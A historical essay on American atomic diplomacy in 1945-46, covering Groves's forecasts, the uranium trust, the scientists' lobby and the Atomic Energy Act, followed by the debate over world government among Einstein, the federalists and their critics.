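In nine months the American position moved from Stimson's proposal of September 1945, which had no inspectors, to Baruch's treaty with fixed penalties and no veto. Baruch presented his plan at the UNAEC's first meeting, so Soviet answers there cannot explain the change. Soviet conduct in Iran and eastern Europe explains part of it. The rest came from disagreements in Washington among officials, generals, senators and scientists about how long the American atomic monopoly would last and whom to trust with it.

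### Who wanted international control, and why

The United States had one good reason to trade away its atomic monopoly, which was that it expected to lose it. According to an official paper published by the Office of the Historian, American pre-eminence would "wane with the passage of time", so Washington should act before other nations had bombs. The debate therefore depended most on how long the monopoly would last. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years meant that the United States had to bargain soon and offer attractive terms, while Groves's estimate of twenty meant that it could hold out.

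Public opinion also helped at first. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, domestic pressure made Truman commit to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had sought any concessions from Moscow in return. The principle was vague enough that people with very different aims could support it.

Many scientists from the Manhattan Project wanted above all to prevent an arms race. They supplied most of the offer's technical content but had little influence over its final form.

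Some officials supported international control partly because they wanted to run the policy themselves. Nobody was clearly in charge of atomic affairs in late 1945, and Bush complained to Stimson that November that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Byrnes was competing with senators over atomic policy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he appointed Acheson's committee partly to keep Congress from taking atomic diplomacy away from the State Department. The consultants believed in the plan they wrote for him, but Byrnes was not strongly attached to its contents and let Baruch change them a few months later.

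Sceptics expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Some thought that negotiating would be enough to satisfy the public, and that failed talks would show voters and allies that Moscow was to blame. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians mostly place Baruch in this group, saying he preferred no agreement to one with further concessions. The historian Shane Maddock mentions the harsher view that the plan was a propaganda ploy from the start. That view is hard to reconcile with Baruch's request, soon after his appointment, to negotiate the abolition of all weapons. He probably wanted an agreement on his own terms and did not much mind failing to get one.

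Groves was sceptical of a world agreement on atomic weapons and set conditions for one. In a paper for Congress in January 1946, he said the United States had two choices: a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" outlawing atomic weapons, or exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies. He had already told senators what enforcement would take, and Time's *The Atomic Age* quotes him as wanting inspectors who could go "into every man's house" and "nose into everyone's business throughout the world". Until such a system existed, he wanted to keep making bombs, at an estimated $500 million a year. Few governments would have accepted inspectors with those powers, and the American Congress probably wouldn't have either.

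### The "atomic secret"

Most Americans believed that the bomb depended on a single secret, which the government could either guard or give away. Truman encouraged this idea in October 1945 by calling American possession of the bomb a "sacred trust". Yet the government had already published the basic physics in August, in a report by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, while withholding the details of manufacture. According to Wu, officials released the report to prevent wild speculation and to relieve pressure from scientists for fuller disclosure.

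Scientists spent months explaining that no single secret existed. Another country could work out the physics for itself, but it would need uranium, huge plants, skilled engineers and a great deal of money. This had little effect on the public. Wu quotes a 1948 State Department publication that found people were less likely to approve of international control if the pollster's question mentioned "bomb secrets". The department thought the phrase triggered an automatic wish to keep the secrets.

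Zaidi and Dafoe collect several polls from these years, some of them from secondary accounts that give only the gist of the question.

| Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries | About 70% opposed |
| September 1945 | Whether the United States could keep the secret for long | About 90% thought it could not |
| October 1945 | International control through the UN Security Council | 17% in favour |
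| October 1945 | Whether countries including Russia should agree that atomic bombs "should never be used as a war weapon" | 67% in favour |
| October 1947 | Whether Russia was making atomic bombs "in quantity" | About 60% thought it was |

The two answers from September 1945 are consistent, since someone can expect a rival to get the bomb eventually and still not want to help. The October figures are more awkward for the American plan. Two-thirds of the public liked the idea of a promise not to use the bomb, which was closer to Gromyko's proposal than to Baruch's, while few wanted the Security Council to take charge. A politician could therefore claim public support for international control without knowing whether voters would accept foreign inspectors at Oak Ridge.

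Secrecy left many officials almost as badly informed, and few knew how small the stockpile was. Zaidi and Dafoe relate that in January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that the air forces would need 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The country had fewer than ten, and none of the bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed for loading atomic bombs. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were. Until then, officials who didn't know the size of the stockpile had overrated the safety of the American monopoly when they compared it with the risks of international control.

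### Groves's forecast and the search for uranium

Groves had more secret information than anyone else, so his forecasts of a Soviet bomb carried the most weight. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian of science Michael Gordin, traces how those forecasts changed during the autumn of 1945 and compares them with other people's.

| Date | Forecaster | Time until a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
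| 28 September 1945 | Groves, at a War Department meeting | 7 to 10 years with a normal peacetime effort |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to a House committee | 5 to 20 years for any leading power |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist, to the same committee | Perhaps 6 years |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to a Senate committee | 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter" |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg, in private | Perhaps 2 years |
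| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years, or about 1951 |
| September 1948 | The CIA | Probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 |

Groves's best-known estimate, that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, assumed that it would work in complete secrecy and without help from abroad. Listeners tended to overlook this condition, and Groves encouraged them to. In December he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren.

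In public, Groves based the forecast on the poor state of Soviet industry and his low opinion of Soviet engineers. He could not mention that he was trying to buy up the world's uranium. Roosevelt and Churchill had created the Combined Development Trust for this purpose on 13 June 1944, with Groves as its chairman. According to an editors' note to a memorandum by Lilienthal, the Trust's main task was to secure uranium and thorium outside American and British territory.

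Groves first had to find out where the ore was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey, code-named the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff read tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. The Combined Development Trust persuaded the Belgian government to sell it the Shinkolobwe mine's entire output, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

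On 3 December 1945, four days after giving senators his longest forecast, Groves claimed in a report to Patterson that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it, and about 65 per cent of the world's thorium (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman...*). Later accounts, including those of Gordin and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, give the first figure as 97 per cent of the world's uranium. This greatly overstates his claim, because the uranium figure covered only mines already operating.

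The rest of the letter was much less reassuring. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, 60 per cent were in South Africa, within the British Empire, and 40 per cent in Sweden. Over a span of ten years or more, and with cost ignored, the Trust's group held only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits, and Russia and Argentina shared the rest. Groves wrote that there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's supply. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

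Stalin did disregard them. He sent geologists across Central Asia and took most of his early ore from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Gordin argues that Groves had identified the right obstacles, since the lack of uranium and ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves underestimated how far a dictator could force an impoverished country to overcome them. He also seems to have made no allowance for Soviet espionage, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster.

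Because the uranium programme was secret, only a small circle could test the forecast against it. A senator who had read the letter to Patterson might have asked what would happen if Moscow ignored the cost. Critics such as Szilard could dispute only Groves's opinion of Soviet scientists, while Groves could hint that he knew more than his critics did. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

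Byrnes passed on the same complacency to Baruch. According to Hancock's record of their meeting, which Wu quotes, Byrnes said the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. He relied partly on Conant, who had learned nothing about Soviet atomic work on a visit to Moscow. Hancock wrote that "the assumption is that they know nothing". Conant's visit was no evidence of Soviet ignorance, because Stalin's project was secret.

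Still, a more accurate forecast might not have softened the offer. Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, thought in December 1945 that the Soviets might need only two years to build a bomb, and he was among the senators most determined to release nothing. He saw a short monopoly as a reason to guard information more closely.

### The scientists' lobby

For two months after Hiroshima, the War Department asked the project's scientists to say as little as possible, and most complied. On 3 October 1945 the department's supporters introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under a commission with wide powers of secrecy and a large role for the armed forces. Scientists at the laboratories saw this as permanent military control of their work and began to campaign against it.

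*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), a thesis on the movement, describes how groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the other main laboratories met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists by 31 October. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which now publishes estimates of nuclear stockpiles. Most of its delegates that November were under thirty-five. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the scientists' arguments, the National Committee on Atomic Information distributed them to civic groups, and from 1946 Albert Einstein chaired an Emergency Committee that raised money.

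The senior scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, Conant, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, stayed out of the campaign in Congress. This suited the campaign, in which about thirty young physicists and chemists could call on legislators and talk to reporters. By December the young scientists had stopped the May-Johnson bill. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then introduced a rival bill for civilian control, and they lobbied for it.

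Groves denied that the Army wanted to control atomic energy. In testimony printed by the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), he called for an independent commission and promised only assistance from the Army. He also said that domestic and international control "can and should logically be separated". Separating them made sense for timing, because the plants at Oak Ridge were losing key staff and Congress could not wait for a treaty. But it meant that Congress would write strict rules on atomic information before anyone knew what a treaty would require.

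The scientists won on civilian control, but they spent much of their effort on it between October 1945 and the following summer, while the government was settling its international offer. Drueding calls international control the aim they most wanted and least understood how to pursue. Pressing senators before a vote had worked on the bill, but it was of little use on the treaty, because Truman and a few advisers made the decisions and an agreement also needed Stalin's consent. In August 1946 the diplomat George Kennan, after meeting some of the scientists, described them as politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

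### The spy scandal and the Atomic Energy Act

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a spy ring. The public learned of it in February 1946, when American reporters broke the story and Canada began detaining suspects. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Groves may have been the reporters' source, though other historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. The news helped supporters of military control. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

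The scandal damaged the case for sharing information. It was also evidence against relying on secrecy, since the United States had less left to protect if Soviet agents had already reached the project, but few people drew that conclusion. Truman stopped pressing for civilian control, and rumours spread that a House committee was about to investigate scientists at Oak Ridge. Some scientists became less willing to support international control openly. That summer the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. Drueding uses FBI documents to argue that the committee's leaders wanted to remove any suspicion of communist influence.

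Congress rewrote McMahon's bill in this atmosphere and passed it on 26 July 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The Atomic Energy Act created a full-time civilian commission and gave the government ownership of fissile material. A Military Liaison Committee could advise on military matters, but the civilian commissioners made the final decisions. As Wu explains, the Act created a class of "restricted data" covering weapons and fissile material, and set heavy penalties for passing it on with intent to harm the United States or help another country. The Act banned any exchange of information on industrial uses until both houses declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

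The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped build the bomb and had secret promises of post-war collaboration. Truman had already refused Britain practical help in April, and the Act made such help illegal. Wu suggests that such restrictions may have made other governments doubt that the United States would give up its monopoly.

The Act allowed for an agreement. Under one section, a treaty approved by the Senate, or an international arrangement approved by Congress, would override any conflicting part of the law. In practice, the Act gave Congress a further say over the timing. American negotiators could not offer industrial information early to show good faith, even if they thought it would help.

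### The tests at Bikini

The Navy and the air forces both wanted to know what an atomic bomb would do to a fleet, and each hoped the answer would strengthen its claim on the defence budget. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Bikini tests of 1946 as a product of this rivalry. The services planned the first test for May, but Truman postponed it until 1 July, officially so that members of Congress could attend. The delay put the test two weeks after Baruch's speech instead of a month before it.

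The second test came on 25 July, the day after Gromyko had rejected the American proposals and the day before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. Nobody in Washington had planned this sequence as a message to Moscow, but Truman chose not to cancel the tests or postpone them until the talks had made progress. On the tests, Wallace was fair to complain in his letter that the United States was arming while it negotiated.

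### Congress and the choice of Baruch

Senators had begun to limit the offer in December 1945. The State Department's plan for the Moscow conference would have let governments begin one stage of control before completing the previous one. Vandenberg and others, angry that Byrnes had not consulted them, went to Truman, who assured them that the United States would release no atomic information without adequate safeguards. Byrnes left important passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. This annoyed Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

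Demobilisation gave Congress another reason for caution. By April 1946, according to Wu, the Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and many Americans saw the bomb as a replacement for them.

Truman needed a negotiator whom senators trusted, because two-thirds of them would have to approve a treaty. He named Baruch on 18 March, ten days before the State Department released the consultants' report. Baruch had advised presidents of both parties and had admirers across Congress. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had put in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress.

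This was a reasonable precaution for a president who remembered that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. A more accommodating negotiator might have reached terms with Moscow and then lost the Senate vote. But the assurances also restricted the disclosure of information, which was one of the few risks the United States would have taken before the Soviet Union opened its territory.

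Truman also gave up more control over the plan than he may have intended. Baruch was angry that the consultants' report had come out before he could influence it, and he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He insisted on a say in policy, and he and Truman later gave different accounts of how much he had been given. Truman recalled that Baruch wanted "public recognition". Baruch had good reason to want a say in a plan he had to defend in public, though vanity probably played a part too.

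Baruch chose colleagues he knew, including the financiers Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the journalist Herbert Swope, with Richard Tolman, who had advised Groves, as scientific adviser. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him. Hancock was not sorry, because he thought that scientists were "unbending and calculating" in their own field and just as inflexible in international affairs.

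## The case for world government and its critics

World federalists thought the main defect of Baruch's plan was that it would have left every state its armed forces. They wanted a world government with limited powers, whose laws would bind individuals as well as states, and most wanted it to take over national armed forces. Their best-known supporters included Einstein, the columnist Dorothy Thompson and Robert Hutchins, head of the University of Chicago. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, attributes their position more to a belief that only a world state could prevent an atomic third world war than to idealism.

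### From sovereignty to atomic war

The federalist argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sovereign states with no common law above them will sooner or later go to war.
2. Great powers would now fight with atomic bombs, and the result would be intolerable.
3. Treaties cannot prevent this, because the only way to enforce a treaty against a sovereign state is to go to war with it.
4. Preventing atomic war therefore requires a government above the states.

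The best-known defence of the first premise was *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) by Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer and literary agent who lived in the United States. Reves argued that war has a single cause, unregulated contact between sovereign groups. Tribes, cities and feudal barons had all fought their neighbours until a higher authority imposed one law on both sides. They often kept their religions, their rulers' ambitions and their trade quarrels afterwards, so Reves concluded that none of these could be the real cause.

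Reves finished the book before Hiroshima, and its great success came afterwards. A sceptical reviewer in The Spectator (1947) attributed this partly to fear and guilt about the bomb, and thought Reves had given readers a scapegoat in the sovereign nation-state. By April 1947, the book had sold hundreds of thousands of copies in the United States and appeared in seventeen other countries, according to Federation's *Interview with Emery Reves* (1947).

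Reves overstated his premise. The United States and Canada are sovereign neighbours and have lived in peace for generations, while a common government did not stop Americans from fighting each other in 1861. But a weaker premise is enough for the argument. If great powers without a common law run some risk of war each decade, and one atomic war would be a catastrophe, they have reason to look for a better arrangement.

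Einstein supplied the second premise in an Atlantic Monthly article in autumn 1945. Time's *Einstein on Politics* identified the broadcaster Raymond Swing as the ghostwriter. Einstein held that atomic energy had only made an old problem more urgent, not created a new one. In the text that Papers Past reproduces, he guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but leave enough people and books to start again. Einstein (1947) was gloomier in *Atomic War or Peace*, expecting little civilisation to survive.

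*One World or None*, a cheap paperback compiled by the Federation of American Scientists in 1946, took this case to a wide public. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* describes it as part of the scientists' effort to explain the full significance of the bomb. Most of the essays were about weapons, despite the title. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what one bomb would do to Manhattan, and Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, argued that no defence was possible. Einstein drew the political conclusion that a supranational organisation should have exclusive control of military power.

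The third premise was an old American argument. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1787 that a league of states could punish a disobedient member only by sending an army, whereas a government that made laws for citizens could send an officer of the court. In *One World or None*, Lippmann applied the same point to the atomic bomb, arguing for world laws that bind individuals.

### Why control of the bomb would not be enough

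If two members of Baruch's Authority had gone to war with conventional weapons, each would have had a strong motive to seize the atomic plants on its soil and make bombs. Federalists believed that atomic disarmament could last only as long as peace did, so a plan that did nothing about other causes of war was unreliable.

A world court could enforce law on individuals only if national governments could no longer resist its officers by force. Federalists therefore had to disarm states generally, and going from owning uranium mines to commanding every large army was a much bigger step than the one Baruch had asked for.

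In 1945 Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. The United States would announce at once that it was ready to give the secret of the bomb to this government, not to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. Because the Soviet Union had no bomb and distrusted those who did, it would write the first draft of the constitution. Three negotiators, one from each country, would then settle the text, and smaller states could join, propose changes or stay out.

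The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) had already identified a weakness in any such offer when he pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that most of the process was no secret. Einstein agreed that the United States would not have the secret for long, which meant he was asking Stalin to give up the Red Army in return for something Stalin could expect to get anyway.

Many atomic scientists shared Einstein's aim of world government but doubted it could be achieved in time. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued in a statement he drafted for the Chicago group that world government was unlikely to come before the arms race became dangerous. Teaching Social Studies gives this as one reason scientists who favoured world government also worked for more immediate goals. They saw international control as a way to gain time and thought Baruch's plan worth supporting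 even if it fell well short of a world state.

### Streit's union and the minimalists

Federalists agreed that a government was needed but disagreed about almost everything else, including who should belong. Clarence Streit, an American journalist who had covered the League of Nations in Geneva, proposed a union of about fifteen democracies in *Union Now* (1939). The proposed members included the United States, Britain, France, the self-governing dominions, and the smaller democracies of western and northern Europe. Other countries could join as they became democratic.

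Streit's union would have had a common citizenship, defence force, market, currency and communications system. Voters would have elected a lower house apportioned by population and a senate that gave extra weight to small states. He offered his constitution only as an illustration and left the final text, including the rules for amending it, to a convention of the founding democracies.

Streit's plan was practical in one respect, since its proposed members already had elections, courts and similar ideas about law. After 1945, however, the war people feared was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and his union would have included the United States but not the Soviet Union.

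In October 1945 some fifty people met at Dublin, New Hampshire, to discuss what should replace the new United Nations Charter. The conveners included Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Owen Roberts, who had just retired from the Supreme Court. The majority called for a world federal government with powers closely limited but adequate to prevent war. Representation in its main legislative chamber would be weighted by resources and industry as well as population. Roberts, Streit and a few others dissented because they wanted the United States to explore a union of free countries at the same time.

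Weighted voting was meant as a compromise between one vote per state, which would let small countries with a few million people in total outvote the great powers, and votes by population alone, which would give China and India about two-fifths of the chamber. Clark and another lawyer, Louis Sohn, later published a scale that gave the four most populous countries thirty representatives each and the smallest countries one. The scale limited the advantage of size, but any such scale had to rate each country's importance, and governments were unlikely to agree on the ratings.

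The United World Federalists adopted a programme close to Dublin's when they formed in 1947. They wanted to turn the United Nations into a limited world government open to all countries, with no right to leave. This government would inspect and police disarmament, try individuals in its own courts, and raise some revenue directly. National forces would keep only what they needed for internal order. Draper (1949), in *World Government*, complained that the official declaration was so general that it avoided the questions on which members disagreed, such as what majority could amend the constitution.

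People who wanted a world government confined to preventing war became known as minimalists. Their main argument was that governments would never accept more. They chose to pursue this goal by amending the United Nations Charter, but amendments require ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the Soviet Union could have blocked the abolition of its own veto.

Einstein was close to the minimalists by 1947. He preferred to limit a world government to security, though he suspected that it might need some economic authority because economic upheavals could lead to war. He wanted voters in each country to elect its representatives by secret ballot, so that they would represent people rather than governments, but he would not have required member states to be democratic in any other way. He also wanted member states to keep only local police and pool the rest of their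 forces, with soldiers from each country serving elsewhere, as the regiments of Austria-Hungary had done. Austria-Hungary was a questionable model for a permanent union, since it broke up into national states in 1918.

### The Chicago constitution

Maximalists thought that a world government that only kept the peace would protect an unjust order and soon lose its support. Hutchins formed a committee of them at the University of Chicago, where physicists had built the first reactor. Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian writer in exile, was its secretary. According to The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023), the committee held ten meetings in its first year and indexed more than a hundred documents. Time reported that when the aviator Charles Lindbergh telephoned to ask what world government was, Hutchins told him to call back in about two years.

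*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948), published in March 1948, made justice the precondition of peace and declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of mankind. The world republic it proposed could tax, issue money, regulate commerce, supervise migration laws and buy out transnational monopolies. It would also help poor states pay for schools and social security. States would keep any powers the constitution did not transfer or forbid, but they would have much less power than under the minimalist programme.

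The committee's method of electing the Council, the main legislature, was intended to combine population with regional balance. It had five steps:

1. Voters elect a Federal Convention, with one delegate for each million people. A state with between 100,000 and a million people has one delegate, and smaller states vote with a neighbour.
2. The delegates divide into nine electoral colleges, one for each region of the world.
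3. Each college nominates 27 candidates from its own region. Nine of them must come from outside the Convention.
4. The whole Convention chooses nine people from each list, three of them outsiders, which fills 81 seats.
5. The Convention fills 18 more seats from anywhere in the world, choosing among people nominated by major international organisations. The Council then has 99 members.

The Convention would have had about one delegate for every million people, or roughly 2,400 delegates for the 1948 world population of about 2.4 billion. The United States would have had about 147 of them, and China, Korea and Japan together about 650. Yet the American and East Asian regions would each have had nine regional seats on the Council. If Britain had stayed out of the American region, the United States would have had one seat for every 16 million people and East Asia one for every 72 million.

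The vote in the full Convention could have undone this apparent generosity to Americans. The draft requires proportional ballots but does not define them. Under a common rule, a group needs just over a tenth of the votes, or 241 delegates here, to be sure of winning one of nine seats. The 147 American delegates could not have guaranteed the election of even one of their own region's nine members. The 650 East Asian delegates, voting together, could have chosen two members from every region's list, including the American one.

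American delegates would still have controlled the nominations. But with 27 places to fill by the same rule, any six of the 147 could have nominated a candidate, and foreign delegates could then have elected that candidate over the objections of the other 141. The quotas for outsiders would complicate these figures without changing the pattern. The system would have rewarded politicians who were acceptable abroad, which makes sense for a world legislature but would have been very hard to defend in the United States Senate.

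No region would have had a veto. The five regions of Asia and Africa would have held 45 of the 99 seats, five short of a majority, at a time when much of their territory was still under colonial rule. The colleges would also have nominated candidates for President, and the Convention would have elected one of them to a single six-year term.

The committee proposed putting the world's armed forces under a Chamber of Guardians, made up of the President and six members of the Council. No more than two Guardians could come from one region, and none could be a serving officer. They would set limits on the size and weaponry of each country's militia, and all forces beyond those limits would belong to the world government.

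An amendment needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the judges of the highest court, and then of two-thirds of the Convention. National parliaments had no say, so a country could have lost a reserved power even if all its delegates had voted against the change. The committee protected only the electoral regions and their seats from amendment, and only until the end of the first constitutional session.

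| | Streit | Minimalists | Chicago draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Democracies first | All countries, with no right to leave | The whole world, in an indivisible republic |
| Representation | A house by population and a senate favouring small states | A main chamber with weighted votes | A convention by population, which elects a council with equal regional seats |
| Powers | Citizenship, defence, trade, money and communications | Preventing war | Preventing war and promoting economic and social justice |
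| Armed force | A union defence force | A world police, with national forces for internal order | World forces under the Guardians, and limited national militias |
| Amendment | Left to the founding convention | Left open | Two-thirds of the Council, the judges and the Convention |

The draft prompted much discussion in *Common Cause*, the committee's journal, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation records that the committee never wrote a second draft.

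### Niebuhr and Morgenthau on community

Niebuhr had argued since the war years that federalists had the order of events backwards. In *Factors of Cohesion*, published in The Spectator in 1943, he wrote that the world community "must grow" and that nobody could manufacture it. He developed the point in his March 1946 essay "The Myth of World Government". Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* explains that Niebuhr thought every community that wrote itself a constitution already had a long history of what he called "organic cohesion". In his view, the American founding had misled people because it looked like a contract among strangers.

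The thirteen colonies had shared a language, a legal tradition and a war against Britain, whereas Americans and Russians had little in common beyond having been allies in the Second World War. Niebuhr also observed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian, which made it a poor basis for living under one law with Russians.

Federalists replied that institutions also create communities. The philosopher Susanne Langer, in *World Law and World Reform*, written in the early 1950s, held that people attach their moral feelings to political institutions because these are the steadiest symbols of their values. She argued that consciences would remain tribal as long as the only institutions were national, even though interests had become global. Some church leaders supported both world government and world community, which Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World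 Community*, described as twin long-term aims of Christian policy.

Both sides have good evidence. Schools, armies and elections helped turn Bretons and Provençals into Frenchmen, but this took generations, under a state that already had the power to make them obey. A world government would need loyalty by its first crisis. If its Council ordered American soldiers to disarm an American militia, the soldiers would have to obey an institution a few months old against their own country. Minimalists hoped that a government with few powers would need little loyalty, but the power to disarm a nation probably requires more than a power over postage or tariffs.

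Hans Morgenthau, who taught at Hutchins's university, conceded more to the federalists than Niebuhr did. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he agreed that permanent peace required a world state. But he thought such a state unattainable under existing conditions, since people did not expect justice from it and would not put it above their own nations. Force alone could not make up for this, because a state without its people's loyalty and some expectation of justice has civil wars. He wanted diplomats to settle particular conflicts first and so build the community that a world state would need.

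A federalist could answer that this work might take a century, while a Soviet bomb was only a few years away. That is a strong reason for urgency, but it does not make people more willing to obey a world government. It is also a reason to prefer the smaller measures Niebuhr favoured. In the same 1946 essay he mentioned transferring knowledge of the bomb to some kind of world judicial body, so he did not oppose every limit on sovereignty.

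### Draper's socialist objection

Hal Draper, an American socialist who was as hostile to Stalin as to capitalism, wanted a world government but thought the federalists had no means of getting one. In June 1949 he criticised the United World Federalists for assuming that wars arise from mutual fear. He quoted James Warburg, a banker and federalist writer, who saw no real clash of vital interests between Washington and Moscow. If that were true, Draper replied, the statesmen who had led the world into two wars must have been idiots. He thought they had wanted markets, colonies and places to invest, and that competing for these had led to war.

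Draper's most damaging argument was that the Soviet regime could not accept the federalists' terms and survive. They wanted Stalin to give up his armed forces, open his economy to foreign inspectors and let foreigners arrest Soviet citizens. Draper argued that a totalitarian regime could not do this because it has to control every possible source of power. The federalists even told doubtful Americans that world government would gradually spread democratic ideas in Russia, which Draper thought was exactly why the Kremlin would refuse.

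Cord Meyer, the president of the United World Federalists, replied that until the United States declared its support for world government, nobody could tell whether Soviet policy was aggressive or defensive, and that the Russians had as much to lose from an atomic war as anyone. Einstein had gone further in 1947. He believed Soviet leaders feared they could not preserve their social structure under a supranational regime, and conceded that they might be partly right, but he hoped that a genuine American offer "might work a kind of miracle in Russian thinking".

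An offer would have been a fair test of Soviet intentions, and little would have been lost by making it. Draper asked what the federalists would do if it failed. They said they would form a federation without Russia, although Clark had warned, in a pamphlet they published, that such a federation was as likely to start a war as to prevent one. Einstein saw the danger and tried to reduce it. He proposed a partial government that would keep no military secrets, let Soviet observers attend every session, impose no penalty for staying out, and admit the Soviet Union whenever it chose to join. These terms would have made the federation less threatening than an ordinary alliance, though Soviet generals would still have faced a single army drawn from most of their rivals.

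Draper doubted that the United States would agree either. He argued that American business needed to expand abroad, and that a government in which other countries had the majority would interfere with that expansion. He also denied that governments had ever united peacefully when their survival was at stake, citing Britain, Italy and Germany. He was right about Germany and broadly right about Italy. Britain is a poor example, because the English and Scottish parliaments agreed to their union in 1707, after a century under the same monarchs.

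He wanted socialist movements to challenge capital everywhere and replace the governments. This would have taken at least as long as persuading them, and nobody knew how to do it in Stalin's Russia. Einstein had already doubted that it would bring peace. He expected that the struggle with the East would probably continue even if the whole West became socialist, as long as its states stayed sovereign. The 1969 border fighting between the Soviet Union and communist China supports Einstein's view.

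### The letter from four Soviet scientists

In the autumn of 1947 Einstein published an open letter to the United Nations General Assembly, asking for a stronger Assembly with delegates elected directly by the people. If the Soviet Union stayed out, he wanted the other countries to go ahead without it. Four Soviet scientists answered him in the Moscow magazine *New Times*: Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences; Alexander Frumkin, an electrochemist; and Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov, who led large research institutes. Under Stalin they could publish only the official view. *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948) is a reprint of the exchange by Einstein's Emergency Committee.

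Soviet scientists argued that world government was an attractive name for the supremacy of American monopolies, which had outgrown their domestic market. They objected that it would require the Soviet people, who had fought foreign armies after 1917 to keep their independence, and colonial peoples, who were still fighting for theirs, to give up that goal. They considered Einstein sincere but said his scheme helped the enemies of peace.

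Einstein replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in early 1948. He accepted that Russians had historical reasons to fear the outside world, and he shared some of their criticism of capitalism. But he denied that capitalism was to blame for every conflict, and found it strange that people who strongly disliked anarchy in the economy would defend it between states. He argued that unlimited sovereignty meant every country reserved the right to pursue its aims by war.

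This was a good reply to the claim that sovereignty protects peace, but it did not address who would have the votes. A federation founded on Western terms would probably have had a non-communist majority, as the United Nations did, and the Soviet Union would have had no army to help it secede. The scientists' warning about colonies also had some merit. Even the generous Chicago draft let the world government administer territories "still immature for self-government" until it judged them ready, without saying how it would decide.

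### The fear of world tyranny

In 1945 Einstein said that "of course" he feared the tyranny of a world government, but that he feared another war more. He thought every government was bound to be evil to some extent. He also believed that a world government was coming in any case, and that the winner of a final great war would impose one by force if states did not create one by agreement.

His judgement compares the risk of atomic war with the risk of tyranny, so it depends on how likely and how bad each would be. Suppose that the harm of atomic war is 10, and that a world government would reduce the chance of it from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the remaining risk being an atomic civil war. The expected reduction in harm is 0.4 × 10, or 4. If the harm of tyranny is 5, the government is worth having unless the chance of tyranny exceeds 80 per cent. If tyranny is as bad as war, the limit falls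 to 40 per cent, and if it is twice as bad, to 20 per cent.

The numbers are invented to illustrate why it matters how long a tyranny would last. National dictatorships have fallen through defeat in war, pressure from abroad, or rebellions with foreign help, and their victims could sometimes escape across a border. A world dictatorship would have no foreign enemies and no border. In 1945 Einstein thought civilisation could recover from an atomic war. Anyone who agreed, but believed a world tyranny might be permanent, could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion.

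Einstein also accepted a good deal of coercion. The world government he proposed in 1945 could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed a majority, and he named Spain and Argentina. He acknowledged that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but did not consider this a threat to peace. Exempting a strong state from a rule applied to weak ones would have made the government unjust from the start, but Stalin would never have joined without the exemption. By 1947 Einstein had ruled out secession and admitted that this might lead to civil war.

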